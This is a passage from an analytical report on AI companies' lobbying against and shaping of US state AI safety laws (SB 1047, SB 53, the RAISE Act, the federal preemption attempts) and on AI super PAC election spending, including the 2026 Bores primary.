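Much of the opposition came from state officials. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium. In late June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. These officials were reliable opponents because they were defending their own authority as well as their residents.

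Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that the moratorium would wipe out state protections against harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill, but said afterward that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the deciding figure. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized use by AI and matters a great deal to Nashville's musicians. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and likenesses, provided those laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that companies could use this condition to challenge almost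 any of the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1 the Senate voted to strike it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. The vote is good evidence that the industry lacked a majority, but not that it had only one supporter in the Senate.

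The defeat still shows that the companies' influence has limits. They had money, a sympathetic White House and a powerful committee chairman, but they lost to governors and attorneys general who had influence of their own. They also needed Congress to act, which is harder than preventing action. The moratorium did best as a little-noticed part of a huge House bill, and failed when senators had to defend it on its own. Companies may do better with technical requests that attract less attention.

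### The second attempt

The companies tried again within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for transparency standards for AI development. The company preferred a single national standard but opposed blocking the states if the federal government failed to act.

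*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, this time hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They dropped it in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, calling the measure "controversial" and saying "both sides are kind of dug in." It also describes a $150 million lobbying war over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading group on the states' side, received money from donor networks focused on AI safety, so not all of the industry's opponents lacked funds.

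### Trump's executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that relied on powers he could use without Congress. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies had to consider whether they could use their discretionary grants to discourage state regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

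The order also directed David Sacks, who still held stakes in AI companies, to help draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal was supposed to leave state child-safety laws alone, probably because of what had happened in July. The following week, Andreessen Horowitz offered lawmakers its own ideas for federal rules, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

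California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But the order could not cancel a state law, and the task force's legal theories had weaknesses. The task force could claim that a state law conflicts with federal law, but there is little federal AI law. It could also claim that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The funding threat was also uncertain, because Congress normally sets the conditions on the money it provides.

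The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but the department still hadn't published it in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). In June, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

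### xAI goes to court

Elon Musk's xAI has been the developer most willing to sue. It challenged Colorado's discrimination law, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the law was the only one Trump's order had singled out. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology."

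A federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law, and state legislators worked on a compromise bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company and the administration together holding back a state AI law. It is less clear how much the lawsuit contributed to the compromise, since Colorado had already delayed the law over objections within the state.

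xAI has done worse elsewhere. It sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4 a judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, as xAI argues, and the company appealed. Another court refused to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed that decision to the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported.

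Even if xAI wins these appeals, it won't establish a national rule. A ruling under the First Amendment could also stop Congress from passing a similar law.

### The March 2026 framework and the bills that followed

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the proposal that Trump had promised in his order. In the four-page framework, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework contained more than two dozen recommendations but didn't explain how to turn them into legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called it "thin on details." Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* noted that the framework would preserve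 some state authority and so was "more nuanced than simple blanket preemption."

How much authority states would keep depends on what counts as an undue burden. A requirement to publish a safety plan might cost a large developer very little, but an official who thinks all such plans are pointless could still call it an undue burden.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would also create federal requirements for frontier AI. The moratorium the House had voted for a year earlier would have preempted state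 laws for ten years without setting a federal standard.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed it, but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step."

In September, Senate negotiators went further. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether that would be a good trade for the public depends on when officials could block a model and which state laws the bill would override. A duty of reasonable care might replace a vague state safety law quite well, but it would be a poor substitute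 for a specific ban on nudification tools.

Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals when a federal bar group met in California in October. The new chief judge of the state's Northern District asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which they will take in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict, and Democrats will be able to block one that overrides state laws without putting much in their place.

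## Did AI companies weaken state AI safety laws?

California and New York have both passed AI safety laws that are weaker than the bills legislators first wrote. Companies and their trade groups had asked for many of the changes, but the governor of each state influenced them at least as much. Comparing versions of the bills shows what was removed, but it is harder to find out who removed it or to judge whether the public lost anything.

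### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarized its main requirements. A developer would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan before starting to train a model;
- be able to shut the model down;
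- assess the model's risks and add reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits.

The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. So did Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, and Imbue, a startup that thought it might someday build models large enough to be covered. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also opposed the bill, telling the speaker of the California Assembly that amendments had improved it but that it still had "substantial problems."

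Anthropic took a middle position, promising in a July letter to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state mainly to check that companies published their safety plans, followed them and told the truth about them, and not to judge the plans' content before any harm had occurred. In return, a company with a poor plan would be more likely to share the liability if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency, remove whistleblower protections for contractors, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

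Some of these requests would have improved the bill. For example, Anthropic pointed out that one passage could be read as forbidding outside testers from examining a model until someone had tested it. Another provision dealt with uniform pricing for computing power, which has little to do with catastrophes. The request about the reporting deadline is more debatable. Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to the incident, but European law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

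A month later, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Legislators had removed the new agency and narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, but kept the short reporting deadline. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it wasn't certain.

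The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

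The first objection has some merit. The Assembly committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. But danger from small models is a reason to regulate them too, not to leave large ones unregulated. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that also focused on the largest models and applied its main duties only to companies with high revenue. It differed from the vetoed bill mostly in how much it required of those companies, so he probably cared more about the burden than his veto message suggested.

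The bill's opponents wanted the veto, but that doesn't show that their lobbying caused it. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him and said the bill would have put California's position as a center of innovation at "tremendous risk." The amount of tax revenue and employment at stake makes this a plausible case of structural power, which a record of his meetings wouldn't reveal.

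### What happened to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The new bill kept SB 1047's safety plans and whistleblower protections but dropped the requirement for a shutdown capability, the ban on releasing unsafe models, the new regulator and liability for catastrophes. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener ended one of his messages announcing the text with "No liability."

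In July the Assembly committee strengthened the bill. It added annual independent audits from 2030, because the experts had recommended outside assessment. Legislators then removed the audits before they passed the bill. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists 13 recent amendments, most of which made the bill easier on companies. Besides dropping the audits, the amendments:

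- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm.

Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. San Francisco Public Press reported that the July draft required companies to report such a theft if it could create safety risks, while the amended version required a report only if the theft led to injury or death. By then the damage might be impossible to contain.

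One change strengthened the bill by widening its definition of a catastrophe. The July draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing, and the final law uses 50.

Nobody has taken credit for the cuts. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions among the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group. When the paper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions." In November Wiener still couldn't recall key details, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower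 protections*. Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom’s tech ties with AI bill* cites a Politico report that one change, which reduced the detail required in some disclosures, came partly at the industry's request.

The trade groups didn't get everything they wanted. In a letter reprinted in the floor analysis, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the recent amendments but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and to be able to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction. Legislators refused both requests.

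The three groups also complained that SB 53 focused on companies with high revenue, since a small company could build a dangerous model too. The experts' report had made the same point, using DeepSeek as its example. So it is hard to blame these groups for the higher revenue threshold, which mainly helps well-funded startups with little income. The threshold fits Stigler's observation that politics often favors small firms.

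Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the main round of amendments. Google took no public position, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation looked even weaker once the bill no longer required audits. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

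SB 53 has much in common with what Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 a year earlier. Companies decide what goes into their safety plans, they have 15 days to report most incidents, and contractors get no new protection. But SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's proposal that companies with poor plans share liability for a catastrophe, so on this point it requires less of developers than Anthropic had been willing to accept.

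The $1 million maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the penalty alone won't deter much. San Francisco Public Press calculated that it comes to $20,000 per life if an incident kills 50 people, but that comparison is a little unfair because the penalty is for breaking a disclosure law and victims can still sue for damages.

### New York's RAISE Act, clause by clause

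New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. AI super PACs later spent heavily in Bores's race for Congress.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that she initially treated it as her best offer. Legislators won back several provisions, and she signed the bill on December 19 on the understanding that they would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's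 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The comparison below relies mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

| Provision | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main threshold | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue, plus a computing threshold | Same as amended RAISE |
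| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Published before release | Published, but not necessarily before release | Published |
| New oversight office with power to write rules | No | Yes | No |

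The revenue threshold excludes AI companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little. City & State New York reports that it would also exclude many Chinese developers. The revenue threshold makes no difference to OpenAI, Google or Meta, which exceed either threshold. Smaller developers that exceed the computing threshold still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

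Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators got $3 million for repeat violations, a tenth of the amount in the bill they had passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027.

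Legislators did better on the reporting deadline. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days, as California does, and requiring reports only for incidents that had definitely happened. The final law gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. However, legislators gave up a requirement for companies to report threats they believe are imminent.

The ban on releasing unsafe models was the biggest loss. Without it, a developer can release a model it knows is dangerous, as long as it makes the required disclosures. But the ban's standard, "unreasonable risk," was vague, and New York had no agency with experience applying it to AI.

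The rewrite also improved the bill in some ways. It created the new office and required large developers to disclose who owns them and pay fees toward the office's costs. The original bill counted a harm as "critical" only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it and the developer couldn't reasonably have prevented it. The final text dropped those conditions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

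Hochul asked for the changes, but that doesn't show who persuaded her. Gounardes blamed "tech and venture capital," which he accused of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us." Hochul did start from a text that California had softened after talks with companies. She also had a legitimate reason to choose it, since matching laws are cheaper to comply with. Trump's order against state AI laws, issued eight days before she signed the bill, gave states another reason to keep their laws consistent.

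### Four questions about the amendments

Anthropic and the trade groups put their requests in writing, so it is unusually clear what the companies wanted in these cases. They pursued those requests through ordinary lobbying of legislators and governors. The third question, whether policy changed because of the companies, has a different answer for each amendment.

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is well documented. It sent legislators a detailed list of proposed amendments in July, and in August it reported that they had adopted many of them. Other groups had raised some of the same objections, so the changes can't be credited to Anthropic alone. The bill was vetoed, so the amendments never took effect. The industry probably helped to remove the audits from SB 53, given who took part in the talks and what the trade groups said afterward, but no document ties the deletion to a particular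 company. There is strong evidence that Hochul caused the changes to the RAISE Act, but the evidence that companies caused her to act is mostly the sponsors' opinion.

On the fourth question, SB 53 can be judged by its stated purpose, which was to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's experts. They had recommended outside assessment, so by that standard the public was worse off without the audits, although it wouldn't have had them until 2030. The weaker rule on stolen weights is also hard to defend, since reporting a theft puts little burden on a company and could let officials prevent a disaster.

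It is less clear that the shift from liability and safety requirements to disclosure hurt the public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting a company decide the details of its safety plan, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside the company should check whether the company follows the plan.

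If this was capture, it was weak, corrosive capture. Both states gained enforceable laws where they previously had none, and the largest developers now face penalties for lying about their safety plans.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and the return of audits

In 2026 Illinois passed the audit requirement that California had dropped. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires third-party audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 and said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT).

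The endorsements are evidence that AI companies don't always try to weaken state safety laws, but they don't prove that the companies had come to favor audits. A developer that expects several states to require audits may support a version it can live with, hoping other states will copy it. In September, Newsom also signed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems in California.

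The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other companies over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Frequent evaluations would catch more because a model can change a great deal in a year, but they would also cost more and could become a formality if there aren't enough qualified evaluators.

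### OpenAI's ballot measure on children and chatbots

Companies can also bypass a state legislature through ballot initiatives. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. The nonprofit Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, and the next month its founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to restore the protections. OpenAI responded with its own initiative. In January 2026 the two sides announced that they would back a joint measure instead. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign committee, and as of April it was the committee's only funder.

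Filing a rival initiative is an effective way to bargain. If two measures on the same subject reach the ballot, voters may confuse them or reject both, and the side with less money has more to lose from a long campaign. Common Sense Media may well have gained more from a deal than from a fight. But the deal also meant that one of the industry's most effective critics on child safety was now campaigning alongside a company it wanted to regulate, and that company was paying for the campaign.

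### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI was much less friendly to some other critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring its business.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home in August, while legislators were still debating the bill. It demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said Musk had not funded Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, also received a subpoena and said it had made insurance harder for the group to get.

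Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with a competitor. He said it is routine in lawsuits to issue subpoenas and have a deputy deliver them.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about Musk and its own funding, but it poorly explains why the subpoena also asked for documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which passed in September, and there is no sign that they changed its text. The likelier harm is that small groups will hesitate to oppose a company that can afford years of litigation.

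### Why state legislatures can be easier to influence

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied how companies take advantage of state legislators' short sessions and small staffs. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly conservative legislators together to write model bills, which the legislators can then introduce in their own states. He compared ALEC's model bills with state legislation and found that legislators relied on them more when they had little time, staff or experience. His book *State Capture* (2019) describes how ALEC and two allied networks became powerful across the states.

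ALEC offers a model "right to compute" act, which would limit a state's power to restrict the use of computing technology, including AI. Montana passed a similar law in 2025.

States also lack expertise in AI specifically. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, partly to make up for this. The 18 that had published reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. Industry influence could explain this, but officials may simply find it easier to describe a new service than an unfamiliar danger.

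Hertel-Fernandez's explanation fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly. California and New York have two of the country's best-staffed legislatures, and both passed strong bills. The weakening happened later or out of public view. In California, an Assembly committee considered SB 53 in secret, along with about 260 other bills, in the last month of the session. In New York, Hochul took nearly all the time she had to decide on the bill, then negotiated directly with its sponsors. A company that wants to soften a law in either state needs to persuade only a few people near the end of the process, which is easier than persuading a majority.

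Those few people matter more because states copy each other's laws. New York's law took most of its language from SB 53, and Illinois used both as models. In Michigan, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner also introduced a transparency bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A concession that companies win in the first state can therefore spread to several others without further lobbying. But legislators can also improve on what they copy, as New York did with its 72-hour deadline and Illinois with its audits.

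## Did AI election spending work?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Most of the candidates they backed in November's close races lost. But winning seats was probably not their only goal. They may also have wanted to deter other politicians from sponsoring strict AI laws, and there is little good evidence on whether the spending had that effect.

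### The model that crypto built

Cryptocurrency companies fund a super PAC network called Fairshake, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, it raised a very large fund, used it against candidates who favored rules the industry disliked, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake doesn't need to attack many people, because if it appears to end one prominent career, other politicians may decide to leave the industry alone.

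In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on the race of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career," a remark that White (2026) recalled in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* after this year's results. In 2024 the industry also spent about $10 million apiece to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats.

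Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady value, and made progress on a broader crypto bill. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes this to Fairshake's spending. However, the same election gave Republicans, who were friendlier to crypto, control of Congress and the White House, so both bills might have advanced without it.

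The ads in such campaigns often have little to do with the donors' industry. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA." Another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior." This makes sense if donors use the ads to reach voters, who mostly care about other issues, and the amount they spend to send a message to politicians.

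### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

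It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it doesn't oppose state laws in general, and pointed out that it supports the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and affiliated super PACs. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson said preemption would be natural if Washington came up with a comprehensive federal approach.

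The nonprofit Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check Carson's claim that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Campaign Legal Center's complaint about dark money therefore applies to the pro-regulation network as well as its opponents.

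### What Anthropic's donations can pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its first announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines." Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads.

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the company's donation to influence elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could be used to help or defeat a candidate at any level of government.

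Anthropic's money can still affect elections despite the restriction. Public First Action can use it for ads that praise politicians without telling anyone how to vote. One ad said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The money also indirectly lets the group spend more on elections. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind must keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's that the group spends on public education lets it spend almost another dollar, from other donors, on elections.

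Transformer also suggested that the confusion helped Public First, because politicians thought it had Anthropic's fortune behind it. If the aim is to reassure legislators who support regulation, their belief that the group has that much money may work nearly as well as actually having it.

Other donations from people at Anthropic can go to campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The company has set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) noted that federal law caps each employee's contribution at $5,000 a year.

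### Meta's committees and the Delaware companies

Meta announced its own super PAC for California state elections in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states the next month. White's $79 million covers only federal races, so it excludes this spending. State legislative campaigns cost far less than congressional ones, and states have passed most of the country's AI laws, so a company that wants to change AI policy may get more for its money in state races.

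Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. Think Big reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and list mail centers as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). An Intercept analysis, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies by late October.

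Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two companies exist only on paper and that established consultants did the work. This would hide the consultants' role, but the super PACs still have to name their donors. The group suggests that consultants may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation, or may fear losing clients if they are seen helping both parties. These motives are fairly ordinary, but the law requires disclosure regardless.

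The Federal Election Commission may take years to decide. In May the news site NOTUS reported that the commission had gone more than a year without the four members it needs to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It already had a backlog of hundreds of cases.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the June 23 Democratic primary was almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future made him its main target, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act than the one that became law, according to CNBC.

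By mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm then spent $450,000 supporting Bores. Both sides kept raising their spending, and the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million on the race, about 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million from Public First.

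Some reports put spending on the pro-Bores side at $18 million or $19 million. Those totals include a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which belongs to neither network.

Some of the attack ads were about immigration and criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors, so the ads probably didn't express the donors' own objection to Bores. Bores made regulating AI a central part of his campaign.

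Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### Why Bores lost

A four-point margin is small enough that $8 million of attack ads could have changed the result. But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much. If ads for and against a candidate work about equally well, AI money helped him overall.

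Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who chose him as his successor. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, thinks the attacks on Bores backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin is not a neutral source. Bores' support might also have grown without a backlash, because little-known candidates tend to gain support as voters learn their names, and $18 million of ads supporting him would have sped this up.

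Lasher's head start is probably the best explanation for Bores's loss, though nobody can rule out that the attacks caused it. Even if they did, Leading the Future gained little in policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Vlasto didn't claim credit for the defeat when Axios asked for comment.

### The November results

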